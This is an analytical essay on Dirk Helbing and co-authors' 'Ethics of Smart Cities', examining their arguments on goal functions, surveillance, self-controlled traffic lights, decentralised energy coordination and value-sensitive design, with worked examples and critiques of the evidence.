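# Dirk Helbing and co-authors on the ethics of smart cities

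## What do Helbing and his co-authors reject in the data-driven smart city?

Dirk Helbing (born 1965) is a German physicist turned social scientist who has taught at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, since 2007. He started with the physics of crowds and traffic. His best-known work, the social force model, treats pedestrians as if forces drew them toward their destinations and pushed them away from one another. He also helped invent traffic lights that set their own signals. Large social models appealed to him too, and he led FuturICT, a plan to simulate the world's economies, governments and epidemics using vast streams of data. FuturICT reached the final round of a European competition for €1 billion but lost.

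In *Ethics of Smart Cities*, Helbing, Fanitabasi and colleagues (2021) argue that planning, optimisation and control are probably not the best uses of digital technology in a city. The nine authors include computer scientists from Pisa and Leeds, a communication scholar from Fribourg and the Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. They draw on complexity science, the ethics of information technology, urban research and the theory of deliberative democracy.

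A smart city, in the broad sense, is one whose infrastructure and services are linked to digital sensing, data processing and automation. Helbing and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the city adopts the technology "for the sake of optimisation, automation, efficiency and control". This definition already includes what they object to, so a city that used sensors only to publish air-quality readings would hardly count as smart.

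Helbing and his co-authors contrast control with self-organisation, which is order that arises from local interactions without a central controller. For instance, pedestrians in a crowded passage tend to form lanes by direction without anyone directing them. Helbing and his co-authors think cities work partly this way, and they fear that a central AI system could replace the order that residents already produce themselves.

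### From automated cities to personalised services

The technology companies IBM and Cisco made some of the earliest attempts to build smart cities. IBM launched its Smarter Planet project and a Smarter City Challenge, and in 2008 Cisco described a Connected Urban Development programme to which it had committed $15 million. A wider vision followed of cities with sensors everywhere and computers optimising everything from traffic flow to waste disposal. Helbing and colleagues report that by 2020 Cisco had given up its efforts to digitise cities. They think the automated city has fallen short of expectations despite the many billions spent on it. Cisco's exit is weak evidence for that, since companies also leave markets when a product doesn't sell well enough.

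Their other piece of evidence is even weaker. They note that in 2019 San Francisco was the only Silicon Valley city in any of five top-ten lists of the world's most liveable cities, and it appeared in just one, in ninth place. But the fact that companies develop digital technology in Silicon Valley doesn't mean its towns are run on data. Liveability scores also depend on things such as crime and the cost of housing, and the comparison doesn't separate these from the effect of sensors and software. The same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion, since Vienna, which has a well-known smart-city programme, came first in the Economist Intelligence Unit's liveability index that year. Neither fact is strong evidence. A useful test would compare similar cities before and after they adopted data-driven systems.

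The next stage was the digital twin, a computer model of a real thing that its operators keep updating with data from the original. Helbing and colleagues accept that twins of infrastructure, traffic, production and the climate are helpful, but they object to twins of people, for reasons discussed in the section on surveillance below.

Some city councils then took back control. In this city-led approach, a council sets its own goals and looks for a specific technical solution to each, rather than handing its services to one company. Helbing and his co-authors clearly prefer this. Their complaint about the next stage, "citizen-centred" or "human-centred" AI, is more surprising, since the name sounds like what they want.

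Helbing and his co-authors have two objections to the data-driven smart city. The first is that putting people at the centre has in practice mostly meant personalised information, products and services, which companies tailor by profiling people. The deeper objection would stand even without profiling: a service that helps each person separately can leave everyone worse off together. For example, a navigation app might send each driver down the quickest street. If that street runs past a school, the app helps the drivers but harms the neighbourhood. More personalisation won't fix this, because the conflict is between people. Helbing and colleagues conclude that human-centred AI lacks the capacity to coordinate and does little to help shared values emerge. This seems right, but they offer no study to support their further warning of fragmented communities and "broken societies".

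### Why a city has no goal function

The paper's central argument concerns the use of computers to choose the best plan for a city. Someone must first define "best" with a goal function, a formula that turns every outcome into one number, so that the computer can look for the highest. A business often has an obvious goal to use, such as profit, and Helbing and colleagues grant that central optimisation typically works well in production and logistics. In a city, prosperity, fairness, health, education, culture and the environment all matter, and improving one can make another worse. A formula that reflected all of these needs would be "difficult, if not impossible" to determine. Whoever optimises a city must therefore make a political choice among many formulas that residents could reasonably defend, even when the choice looks technical.

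A small example shows where the politics enters. Suppose a city has two traffic plans and scores each from 0 to 10 on speed and on clean air. Plan A gets 8 for speed and 4 for clean air. Plan B gets 5 and 8. Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to speed, so that clean air gets 1 − *w*. Then:

- Plan A scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- Plan B scores 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

Plan A wins only if 4 + 4*w* is greater than 8 − 3*w*, so *w* must exceed 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, plan B wins by 6.5 to 6. Better sensors could make the four scores more accurate, but they cannot determine whether speed deserves 50% of the weight or 60%.

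A survey can show what residents value, but the city still has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose three residents would give speed weights of 90%, 50% and 50%. The average is about 63%, so a computer that averages the weights picks plan A. Yet two of the three residents prefer plan B, so plan B would win a vote. The city also has to choose a scoring scale, which can change the result. If an engineer halves all the clean-air scores, perhaps because the city's air is already good by national standards, the speed weight above which plan A wins falls from 4/7 to 2/5, and plan A wins at equal weights.

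A good reply to this criticism is that optimisation can produce more than one answer. A computer can list every plan that no other plan beats on all counts, show how much speed or air quality would be lost under each, and leave the choice to politicians. Experts who worked on the *Smart City Charta* (2017), published by BBSR, Germany's federal institute for building and urban research, took roughly this view. They thought simulations could give decision-makers a better basis for comparing planning options, but that data could yield only recommendations, not decisions. They pointed to Stuttgart's fine-dust alarm, where the city had to argue about incentives and bans however good its measurements were.

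The reply largely succeeds, and it also brings out another fault in the single formula. A plan C that scored 6 on both counts would be cleaner than A and faster than B, and a council might well settle on it as a compromise. But its weighted score would always be 6. Plan A beats that whenever speed has more than half the weight, and plan B beats it whenever speed has less than two thirds, so at least one of them always beats C. A computer that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never choose the compromise, whatever weights the council gives it, though a list of trade-offs would include it.

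So the argument counts against letting a formula make the final choice, but much less against using optimisation to inform that choice. Helbing and colleagues seem to accept this, since in their city-led approach the council sets the goals and technology serves them. Their remaining worry is about what goes into the list of options. Somebody decides which plans to model and which effects to score, and qualities that are hard to measure, such as the character of a street, tend to drop out before any politician sees the list. They therefore want reason and experience to complement the models. They also argue separately that central optimisation can do worse than local control even when everyone agrees on the goal. Their main example is self-controlled traffic lights.

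### Surveillance

A computer meant to optimise everything needs data about everything, including people. Helbing and his co-authors regard mass surveillance as the basis of many smart-city concepts, and they say it leads to profiling, targeting, behavioural manipulation and discrimination. Helbing calls this manipulation big nudging, which means steering many people's behaviour with personalised prompts based on data about them. He and his co-authors argue that such practices violate informational self-determination, a person's right to decide who may use data about them and for what. As remedies, they propose value-sensitive design and personal data stores.

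Their sharpest example is predictive policing, the use of algorithms to forecast crime. They cite its high rate of false positives and its bias against people of colour and poorer people. An invented example shows how false positives can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose that 500 people in a city of 500,000 will commit a serious offence next year. A tool that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 450 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones. Although the tool sounds accurate, more than nine in ten of the people it flags would be innocent.

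Helbing and his co-authors point to discrimination in face recognition algorithms, and they say that California responded by banning the technology in public spaces, at least temporarily. The Californian law only barred police from running face recognition on officers' body cameras, and it lapsed after three years.

Digital twins of people combine several of these problems. Any model can contain misleading correlations or fit old data too closely. Helbing and colleagues add that when a model represents a person, its users may ignore whatever they cannot measure, treat the person as a thing, and mistake the model for reality. A wrong model of a bridge can also do harm, but people have privacy to lose and a right to contest the result.

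How much of this goes on in actual smart cities? Heezen, Pesch and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to changing values*, give a partial answer from Rotterdam. They selected 37 projects that use sensors, with the help of city officials whom Heezen had interviewed in 2018, and sorted them by two questions: whether the data are personal, and whether the purpose is service or surveillance. Nineteen projects collected impersonal data for a service, such as monitoring air quality or waste. Eight used impersonal data for surveillance, which in this scheme includes controlling traffic flows. Six used personal data for a service. Only one collected personal data for surveillance, and the few others fell on the borderlines. (The published counts add up to 38, so one of them must be slightly off.)

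This is weaker evidence against the claim that surveillance underlies the smart city than it first appears, because the sample is skewed towards projects that municipal staff knew about. Heezen and colleagues warn that the police or the benefits agency, where one would look for predictive policing, may run the riskier projects.

Heezen and colleagues also asked how each project might change. One of their cases is Talking Traffic, a national scheme with 27 partners, in which a phone app connects road users to traffic lights and road signs to make travel smoother and safer. But the data are part of individual mobility profiles, which have commercial value, and many of the partners are private companies with a reason to reuse them. Across the sample, the researchers judged that 28 projects could come to threaten at least one value. Privacy was at stake in 22 of these, and the balance of power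 between citizens, governments and companies in 19. These are the researchers' own guesses, which they call speculative, and they didn't ask any residents. Still, the study suggests a better version of the surveillance objection. Most projects don't set out to watch anyone, and the danger comes from what someone may later do with the data.

The law has also moved since 2021. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025. Several items match the objections of Helbing and his co-authors, but each ban is narrower than the objection:

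| Objection | What the AI Act prohibits | What remains lawful under these bans |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Most ordinary nudging |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts about places; tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
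| Face recognition | Live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as searches for missing people; building databases by untargeted scraping of face images | Searches of recorded footage, under other rules |
| Profiling | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | Profiling to personalise a service, within data protection law |

None of the Act's bans covers digital twins of people as such. The Act also doesn't address the goal-function problem, since a city can obey every ban and still use a formula to decide between clean air and speed. And it doesn't bind cities in Switzerland, where Helbing works.

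### Data in place of votes

Helbing and colleagues write that Germany's Smart City Charter "partly went so far as to suggest a post-decision and post-voting society". They quote page 43 of the charter as stating that behavioural data can replace democracy as society's feedback system.

The sentence is on page 43 of the 2017 BBSR volume, in the summary of a talk by Roope Mokka, founder of the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki. It isn't part of the charter, which takes up the volume's opening pages and is followed by a long record of the talks and workshops that led to it. Mokka was speculating about a future in which digital technology disappears into the surroundings, and he listed six "visions or disruptions" that this might bring. They included a society without ownership, a society without markets and, last, the "post-voting society", in which there is less need for elections because computers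 already know what people do and want.

Mokka didn't recommend it. On the next page he urges cities to develop smart-city projects above all for purposes such as climate goals, citizens' autonomy and democracy. A chart from his talk contrasts a smart city that stands for "efficiency and control" with one that stands for "emancipation and emergence", which he favours. Helbing and his co-authors want something very close to this, so they are wrong to treat him as an opponent.

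The charter's own guidelines are consistent with this. The official English text, in the bilingual edition of BBSR's *Smart City Charta* (2017), includes a guideline on transparency, participation and co-creation, which says that municipalities should use digital technology to explain political decisions and involve civil society in them. Algorithms "must not replace democratically elected bodies", and local governments must disclose the criteria for automated decisions. A smart city should also give its residents safe spaces without violating their civil liberties through surveillance. In the longer German volume, the experts described a worst case for 2040 in which algorithms set society's goals and make political debate superfluous. The 70 or so representatives of government, research, business and civil society who took part in the process wanted to avoid this outcome.

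BBSR published a revised edition of the *Smart City Charta* in May 2021, five months before Helbing's paper came out. The new edition leaves out Mokka's talk but keeps the guidelines, including the sentence about algorithms and elected bodies. By then the federal government was using the charter to guide its ten-year programme of model smart cities.

Helbing and his co-authors could fairly have criticised one passage in the 2017 volume. In the experts' best case for 2040, automated processes make urban development more democratic because data reveal what people want in common. This assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want for their city, and often it doesn't. For example, someone who drives to work every day may vote for a tram. Still, the idea is much milder than abolishing elections, and the same scenario has citizens actively shaping how the city runs.

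Automated city management is nonetheless a more serious prospect in 2026 than it was when Helbing and his co-authors wrote. For *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven city managers in Quebec about scenarios in which municipal AI makes decisions instead of assisting with them. Jieutsa traces a drift toward "self-operating governance", where officials supervise algorithmic systems but no longer run them. The interviews show that the idea has moved from think-tank talks to city managers, although eleven people discussing scenarios can't show how many cities have adopted it.

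There is also some evidence of actual use, from a single town. Guillaud (2026) reports in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?* that the journalist Steven Hsieh sent 150 records requests to more than 120 American local governments, asking for the chatbot conversations that officials had used in drafting rules and policies. Only one city manager, Lee Spell of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, handed over a full history. It covered 1,974 ChatGPT sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. Hsieh thinks the record shows how AI can gradually weaken human judgement in important administrative decisions.

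Kingsland's case differs slightly from the danger that Helbing and his co-authors described, because nobody there wired up the streets or wrote a goal function. But a chatbot that helps draft a local rule also balances competing aims, and the weights it gives them are harder to find than in the traffic example because no one wrote them down.

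## Does local self-control work better than central optimisation?

*Ethics of Smart Cities* takes its main technical evidence from traffic lights. Helbing and colleagues argue that junctions which respond to their own traffic can outperform a control centre, and they draw a wider lesson about running cities. The method comes from *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008), which Stefan Lämmer, then a traffic researcher at Dresden University of Technology, wrote with Helbing.

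### Why a city's lights are hard to optimise

The traffic lights at each junction can give green to different streams, in different orders and for different lengths of time, and each choice changes the traffic that reaches the next junction. With ten options at each of 100 junctions, there are 10^100 combinations. The problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that every known method guaranteed to find the exact optimum can take impractically long on large networks. Even a supercomputer can't find the optimum for a city in real time.

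Traffic engineers usually compute plans in advance for standard situations, such as the morning rush or a weekend. The junctions share a cycle time, which the worst bottleneck normally determines, and engineers stagger the greens so that a platoon (a group of vehicles travelling together) reaches successive lights on green, in a "green wave". Lämmer and Helbing list several faults in this approach. Greens have to be longer than the average traffic needs, in case more cars arrive, so cross traffic waits unnecessarily. Quiet junctions have to follow a cycle that suits the busiest one. A green wave helps one direction and tends to obstruct the others. The plan is also designed for an average situation that never occurs exactly.

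Lämmer and Helbing propose a rule of thumb that each junction computes live. They reason that a solution 95% as good as the optimum for the actual traffic should beat a perfect solution for average traffic, though the 95% is only an illustration. The difficulty of finding the optimum doesn't by itself favour local control, since a control centre could also use live data and approximations, so the case for self-control depends on how well the rule performs.

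### How a self-controlled junction decides

The idea came from pedestrians at a narrow doorway. People push through in one direction until the crowd on the other side builds up enough pressure to reverse the flow. Lämmer and Helbing gave each stream of traffic a similar "pressure", and the stream with the highest value gets the green:

priority = *n* / (*p* + *s* + *g*)

- *n* is the number of vehicles that the junction expects to serve. It includes the queue, the vehicles that will join before the queue clears, and any platoon that will arrive just as it clears.
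- *g* is the green time needed to serve them.
- *s* is the time still needed to change the lights safely, which is usually 3 to 8 seconds at the start of a change.
- *p* is a penalty for interrupting the stream that has green now. It equals the extra wait from having to change back later, averaged over that stream's vehicles. For the stream that already has green, *p* is zero.

A street's priority is the number of vehicles it can serve per second, counting both the time needed to switch the lights and a penalty for switching. Suppose a one-lane side street has a green light, with six cars left to serve and no more on the way. A lane discharges about one car every two seconds, so these cars need 12 seconds and the street's priority is 6/12 = 0.5. Eight cars are waiting on a two-lane main road, which discharges one car per second. If switching takes five seconds, the penalty is also five seconds,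 and the main road's priority is 8/(5 + 5 + 8) = 0.44. This is lower than the side street's priority, so the side street keeps its green light.

Now 12 more cars come into range on the main road, timed to arrive just as the queue there would clear. The expected number rises to 20 and the priority to 20/(5 + 5 + 20) = 0.67, so the lights change and the 12 cars pass without stopping, in a green wave that nobody planned. Counting the delays directly gives the same answer. Finishing the side street first would delay 20 cars by 12 seconds each, or 240 car-seconds. Switching at once would delay six cars by 25 seconds each, plus five seconds each for changing back, or 180 car-seconds.

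Used alone, this formula can leave a small stream waiting forever. While the main road has green and still has cars to serve, its priority is 1. The side street's priority can't even reach 0.5, however long its queue grows, because one lane discharges only half a car per second. Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a second rule, which overrides the first once a stream's expected number of vehicles reaches a critical value:

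critical number = *qT* × (*M* − *z*) / (*M* − *T*)

Here *q* is the stream's average arrival rate, *T* the desired interval between greens, *M* the longest interval allowed, and *z* the interval that would result if the stream got its green now. For a side street with 180 cars an hour, a desired interval of 120 seconds and a maximum of 180, the critical number is six cars when *z* is 120 seconds, three at 150 and zero at 180, so even a single car gets its turn. The junction serves overdue streams in the order they became overdue, giving each a green until its queue clears or a maximum green time runs out.

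The second rule also protects the network. Lämmer and Helbing simulated two linked junctions that kept each green until the queue was gone, a policy that is optimal at one of these junctions in isolation. When linked, each junction held green for already empty streets while keeping traffic from reaching the other, and the queues grew without limit even though there was enough capacity. The combined rule kept the queues stable under the same inflows. Good local decisions can therefore add up to a bad result, and in this case preventing that required a deliberately designed safeguard.

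### Simulations and a street test

Lämmer and Helbing first simulated a single junction with four streams of traffic. They compared their method with a fixed 120-second cycle whose green times matched the average traffic. The priority rule alone beat the fixed cycle in light traffic but broke down when traffic used more than about 60% of the junction's capacity. The safeguard alone always did worse than the fixed cycle. The combination of the two beat the fixed cycle at every level of traffic.

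They then simulated an irregular network of 81 junctions, where self-control again produced much shorter queues, up to the point where the first junctions overflowed. But the setup favoured self-control, because the lights it was compared with followed a 90-second cycle with random offsets between junctions. They therefore had no planned green waves, which are the main benefit of planning junctions together. The simulations also allowed only one stream at a time through each junction.

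A later simulation had a tougher baseline, a set of lights that engineering firms and the city had already tuned for pedestrians, cars and seven bus and tram lines. TU Dresden (2009), reporting on its own researcher's work, said that Lämmer's method more than halved the time public transport spent waiting at these lights, and that cars got through 9% faster than with a classical green wave.

The best evidence comes from a street in Lucerne. Karrer, Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Praxistest in Luzern zeigt*, describe a test at two neighbouring junctions that carry 18,000 vehicles and about 700 buses a day. In January 2020 the city ran its existing system for one week and self-control for the next. The existing system already adjusted to traffic, and Karrer and colleagues call it well configured and up to date. Genser, Neuenschwander and Kouvelas (2020), in *Wirkungsanalyse Selbst-Steuerung*,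 carried out the evaluation at ETH Zurich and also checked the traffic counts. Average waits fell for all three groups:

| | Existing system | Self-control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 6 s | 4 s | −33% |
| Pedestrians | 35 s | 30 s | −14% |
| Cars | 35 s | 27 s | −23% |

Waits of more than a minute also became 75% less frequent for pedestrians. These results are impressive because the controller didn't simply move delay from one group to another. Still, the test covered only two junctions and one week per system. The city had added nine detectors, some 180 metres before the stop line, so part of the gain may come from earlier information rather than the method. Two of the five authors, including Lämmer, founded the company that now supplies the system. Stadt Luzern's *Praxistest Selbst-Steuerung* notes that the company's predecessor was looking for a Swiss pilot site when the city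 took up the offer.

The Lucerne comparison also didn't test local control against central optimisation, since neither system optimised a whole network. Trials in Hamburg and Bremerhaven came closer, comparing network-wide control based on traffic models with conventional local rules and with fixed plans. No method was clearly better on delays or stops. In real traffic, the network-wide method tended to do slightly better than the local rules, though not throughout the day. Lämmer's rule might have beaten both, but these trials don't support the general claim that local control is better.

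Helbing and colleagues cite Carlos Gershenson's *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (2004) for their statement that self-organised lights may outperform classical control. That work used a simpler network than a real city's. Lämmer and Helbing describe it as regular, with periodic boundaries, so cars that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one.

### Rules and machine learning

A control system can also learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries signal changes in a simulator, receives higher scores for results such as shorter queues, and gradually makes the high-scoring changes more often. Helbing and colleagues report that self-control performs "surprisingly well" against such programs, which need a lot of computing to learn how traffic behaves. But they conclude that hybrids, which build the knowledge behind an analytical rule, such as the physics of queues, into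 the learning program, are best.

If hybrids outperform Lämmer's rule, the rule is a very good starting point for traffic control but not the best available controller. The comparison doesn't settle whether control should be local, because a learning program can run separately at each junction or for a whole network. The only evidence the paper cites that hybrids perform better is a preprint by Helbing and Marcin Korecki, a researcher in Helbing's group.

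Korecki and others continued this work in the research project Co-Evolving City Life. The preprint appeared in a journal as *Analytically Guided Reinforcement Learning for Green IT and Fluent Traffic* (2022), according to the publication list in the European Union's record of the project (CORDIS, *Co-Evolving City Life*). Korecki then published papers on how adaptable and sustainable learned signal control is (2022) and on combining meta-learning (learning how to learn) with self-organisation (2023).

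*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), by Cesare Carissimo, Korecki and Damian Dailisan, concerns the loss that arises when everyone chooses for themselves, known as the price of anarchy. Suppose ten drivers can each choose between a road that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes a minute for every driver on it. All ten can end up on the second road, because none of them would save time by switching, and they spend 100 minutes in total. If five took the first road, the total would be 75 minutes. Individual choices therefore don't always produce an efficient result, and drivers sometimes need outside coordination.

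### Flexible households

Helbing and colleagues make a similar argument about electricity. Power companies can reduce peaks in demand by controlling household appliances centrally. They object that this would override people's freedom and is unnecessary, because most people are willing to adjust their use, with a flexibility of "around 48% on average". If everyone were 50% flexible, peaks would shrink almost as much as with 100% flexibility.

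Both figures come from *Appliance-level Flexible Scheduling for Socio-technical Smart Grid Optimization* (Fanitabasi and Pournaras, 2019). Fanitabasi and Pournaras also co-wrote the ethics paper. In February 2018, 51 volunteers used a phone app for four days to enter when they planned to run appliances and how far they could shift the start. Someone who wants to boil a kettle at 18:00, give or take two minutes, gives the program five possible starting times. The volunteers were recruited through a campaign across universities. Most were men, and nearly three quarters of those who reported their level of education had a master's degree.

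The 48% is the average weight that the simulation gave to the volunteers' own comfort, as opposed to the common goal of steady demand. It describes an attitude, not how much electricity use people shifted. The researchers derived the weight from answers, on a scale from 0 to 4, to the statement "I would like to accept discomfort to make more efficient energy usage." The published answers average 2.06, or 51% of the maximum, which fits a comfort weight of about 48% if willing people get a low weight. The share that corresponds to willingness is therefore nearer 52%.

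The main results come from a simulation, in which no real appliances were rescheduled. Fanitabasi and Pournaras represented the volunteers as software agents and estimated their appliances' consumption from data on 20 British households and typical models. They compared comfort weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 by measuring the variance of total demand over the day, which is low when demand is steady. A weight of 0.5 did almost as well as 0, which is the basis for the claim about 50% flexibility.

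But a comfort weight of 0.5 may be much closer to full cooperation than it sounds. Suppose two households each want to run a one-kilowatt oven at six o'clock. Demand over the next two hours is 2 kW and then 0, with a variance of 1. If one household waits until seven, demand is 1 kW in both hours and the variance is 0. If the discomfort of waiting is also 1, waiting and not waiting score the same with equal weights. Measured in watts, however, the variance without waiting is 1,000,000, so the household will wait. Fanitabasi and Pournaras scaled discomfort to run from 0 to 1 but describe no such scaling for variance, which reaches hundreds of millions in their results. If they didn't scale it, almost any comfort weight below 1 would make people nearly fully cooperative. The choice between speed and clean air has the same problem of scales.

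Two other results suggest the claim needs qualifying. When the simulated agents offered only the ten plans closest to what people wanted, flexibility reduced the variance by just 4%, compared with 44% when they chose from a somewhat wider range. With the wider range, the variance rose by 62% when 30% of the households stopped cooperating. So a city would need a reasonable range of options from most households, though it might not need full cooperation from each one.

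### Is EPOS an alternative to optimisation?

The program that coordinated these households is called I-EPOS, a version of the EPOS algorithm. It arranges the households' agents in a tree, and then:

1. Starting at the bottom, each agent picks one of its plans. It weighs the household's discomfort against the variance of everyone's total demand.
2. It adds this plan to the sum of the plans below it and passes the new sum up.
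3. The agent at the top works out the total and sends it back down.
4. The agents choose again in the light of the new total. In this study they did so 50 times.

No central computer ever holds everyone's preferences, which benefits privacy, though less than it appears to. An agent at the bottom of the tree has no agents below it, so the sum it passes up is its own plan, which its parent can read unless some further protection hides it. In a balanced binary tree, about half of the agents are at the bottom.

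Helbing and colleagues present EPOS as collective learning and recommend decentralised cooperation "rather than centralised optimisation". Fanitabasi and Pournaras themselves call it decentralised optimisation, which is accurate because every agent works towards the same goal function, low variance, which the designers chose. EPOS decentralises the data, the computation and the right to refuse. Households decide which plans to offer and how much their comfort counts, and for many appliances the result is only a recommendation. These are good reasons to prefer it to a company that switches off people's ovens. But the study never compared EPOS with a central optimiser using the same plans, so it can't show that decentralisation is as efficient, let alone more efficient.

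The Lucerne controller is also an optimiser. It no longer uses the 2008 formula. Each second it generates about 10,000 possible signal sequences, scores them by a weighted sum of waiting times and stops over the next two minutes, and follows the best one until the traffic changes.

### From traffic to politics

Helbing and colleagues conclude that a decentralised approach is "more compatible with democratic principles than a centralised control approach" imposed on a whole city. The step from traffic to democracy is the weakest part of the argument. Almost everyone wants shorter waits and fewer power cuts, and engineers can measure both to find out which controller works better. But the case against central planning assumes that residents disagree about what the city should aim for and that no formula can settle the disagreement. The success of self-controlled lights shows that decentralised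 control can be efficient when people agree on the goal. It does not show whether such control suits a decision like replacing parking spaces with a tram line, where a local controller has no equivalent of a queue to respond to.

Traffic lights involve political choices even when they are self-controlled. The 2008 formula counts vehicles, so a full bus has no more weight than a car with one person in it. Lucerne ran its test because priority for buses was making pedestrians wait. The controller could reduce this conflict, but the developers and the city still had to choose the weights for each group. The city also required the lights to hold back traffic heading for the centre when the roads there were full. Karrer and colleagues think explicit weights and rules make it easier to discuss such choices with politicians and the public. That would be a democratic gain, but a central computer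 with published weights would provide it too.

Letting each neighbourhood choose its own weights would decentralise the decision itself, but it might not be fairer. A wealthy district could favour its own pedestrians and push queues into the next district, whose residents would have no say. Someone would have to set limits for everyone, just as Lämmer and Helbing had to add a rule so that traffic on the main road couldn't keep drivers on the side street waiting forever.

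## What does value-sensitive design ask of a city's data and AI?

Helbing and colleagues want cities to use value-sensitive design for their data and AI. This is a family of methods for finding out what the people affected by a technology value and building those values into it from the start. Batya Friedman, an American researcher in human-computer interaction, began developing it for information systems with colleagues in the 1990s. The methods are relevant to a traffic controller, for example, because most of the people who wait at its lights will never meet the person who chose its weights.

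### How designers look for values

Stone (2021), in *Design for values and the city*, says value-sensitive design usually combines three investigations. Designers identify the values at stake, study what the people affected need and want, and find out how the technology can address both.

Friedman and David Hendry have proposed 17 methods for value-sensitive design, and Helbing and colleagues single out two. Stakeholder analysis identifies everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it. If a city puts sensors in its streetlights, the stakeholders include the technicians who read the data and anyone who walks past or sleeps nearby. Value source analysis records who holds each value. The city may want to save energy, an engineer may want complete data, and a resident may want a dark bedroom. Writing this down makes it harder to present the engineer's preference as the public's.

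Designers must then turn values into requirements. For example, they might turn privacy into the norm that streetlights must not reveal who walked past, and then require a motion sensor instead of a camera to meet that norm. People who agree that privacy matters can still disagree about these steps, since some would accept a camera that blurs faces.

According to the peer-review record, an anonymous reviewer complained that Helbing and colleagues never made clear which of the many methods they meant. The reviewer demanded major revisions and then approved the new version. The published paper names the two methods above and, at the reviewer's suggestion, recommends envisioning cards, a deck of prompts for thinking about a technology's long-term effects. But Helbing and colleagues don't apply any of these methods to the systems they propose. The other reviewer thought a position paper could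 leave such details to later work. That is reasonable, but it means the paper gives no evidence that the methods work in a city.

The same reviewer objected to a table in which the authors contrast two kinds of smart city. The draft described the value-sensitive city as organised from the bottom up, although value-sensitive design also works in top-down organisations. The published table, slightly reworded here, corrects this:

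| | Conventional smart city | Value-sensitive smart city |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Centred on technology | Value-sensitive |
| Organisation | Top-down control | Hybrid adaptive approach |
| Governance | Public–private partnerships | Many stakeholders, inclusive and collaborative |
| Citizens | Producers of data | Active digital citizens who give informed consent |
| Technology | Data-driven | Ethical and citizen-centric |
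| Data | Proprietary | Open data, digital rights |
| Driving forces | Politics and companies | Society and social capital |

The correction fits Helbing and his co-authors' traffic example, in which each junction was controlled locally but needed a common rule to keep the network stable. Some of the other contrasts are loaded. A system could be both "data-driven", which describes how it works, and "ethical", which praises it. Open data is also a good policy for air-quality readings but a bad one for records of residents' journeys.

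Stone raises a more basic problem, which is that people who use these methods are often vague about what values are and which ones matter in a given case. Some philosophers would solve this by choosing one ethical theory as the foundation. Stone replies that designers would then have to justify the theory, so the argument would only move elsewhere. Stone instead offers six rules of thumb for cities:

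- Study a specific technology, such as street lighting, not "smart" technology in general.
- Look at its effects on other systems. Self-driving cars, for instance, might make it possible to darken motorways.
- Learn its history.
- Consider what it symbolises.
- Ask what people find valuable about it before trying to define values in the abstract.
- Expect the answers to change.

Helbing and colleagues adopt all of these except the one about symbolism, but they apply some of them loosely. Stone wants designers to know the history of the technology itself. For example, French revolutionaries smashed street lanterns, which people saw as instruments of policing, so today's worries about lamps with cameras continue an old conflict. Helbing and colleagues instead use this rule to introduce a general account of how governments have restricted rights since the "war on terror". They also promise to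 highlight what is important to citizens instead of using abstract definitions, but they then present a chart of 18 abstract values, from privacy to flexibility, and don't report asking any citizens.

Leaving out symbolism matters too. People feel safer on brightly lit streets, but researchers dispute whether more light actually improves safety, and strong contrast between light and dark areas can make it harder to see. A planner who lists "safety" as a requirement still has to decide whether to reduce crime or the fear of it.

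### What Utrecht's bus stops show

In 2019 the Dutch city of Utrecht introduced 300 bus stops with plants on their roofs. Helbing and colleagues praise the stops because they attract bees, capture fine dust, store rainwater and reduce summer heat. The shelters also use eco-friendly materials, and their transparent design makes people feel more secure. The authors give no measurements of these benefits, and their source is a news item from Sempergreen, a company that sells green roofs.

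Even if the benefits are small, the example shows that one design can serve several values. Helbing and colleagues argue that a designer who faces many values alone may feel overwhelmed. A mixed team, they say, can look for an invention that satisfies more of those values, so ethics gives engineers ideas as well as constraints.

But a bus stop is an easy case, because a planted roof takes nothing away from the passengers. In the two traffic plans discussed earlier, speed and clean air conflict. Plan A scored 8 for speed and 4 for clean air, and plan B scored 5 and 8. Suppose a team invents a plan that scores 7 on both. Its weighted score is 7 whatever the weights, so it beats plan A unless speed has more than 75% of the weight, and it beats plan B unless speed has less than a third. People whose weights fall between those limits can agree on the new plan, but drivers in a hurry and people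 with asthma may still prefer the old ones. Good design can therefore reduce a conflict without ending it, and Helbing and colleagues accept that balancing the remaining goals takes political negotiation and public deliberation.

### Who is responsible for an automated decision?

Helbing and colleagues think designers should also make it possible for people to take responsibility. This requires knowledge, free choice and control, and they argue that AI can undermine all three:

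- **Knowledge:** an official who can't tell how a model reached its result can truthfully claim not to have known what they were doing.
- **Free choice:** a person whom a system has nudged or manipulated can say that the choice wasn't really theirs.
- **Control:** an autonomous system may act without anyone being able to direct it.

Requiring a human to approve each decision doesn't necessarily help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers proposed apps to help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Helbing and colleagues warn that such a program can acquire "epistemic authority", meaning that people trust it over their own judgment and simply carry out its recommendations.

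The United Nations' telecommunication agency, the ITU, and its urban programme, UN-Habitat, have since addressed similar problems in their Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era, launched in November 2026. According to ITU's *Publications* page, the toolbox's first report includes an eight-step implementation cycle, risk-based safeguards, measurement tools and templates. Gibson (2026), in *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities*, lists its four core rules: start with the urban problem, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, strengthen safeguards as the possible impact grows, and recognise that not using AI can be a responsible choice.

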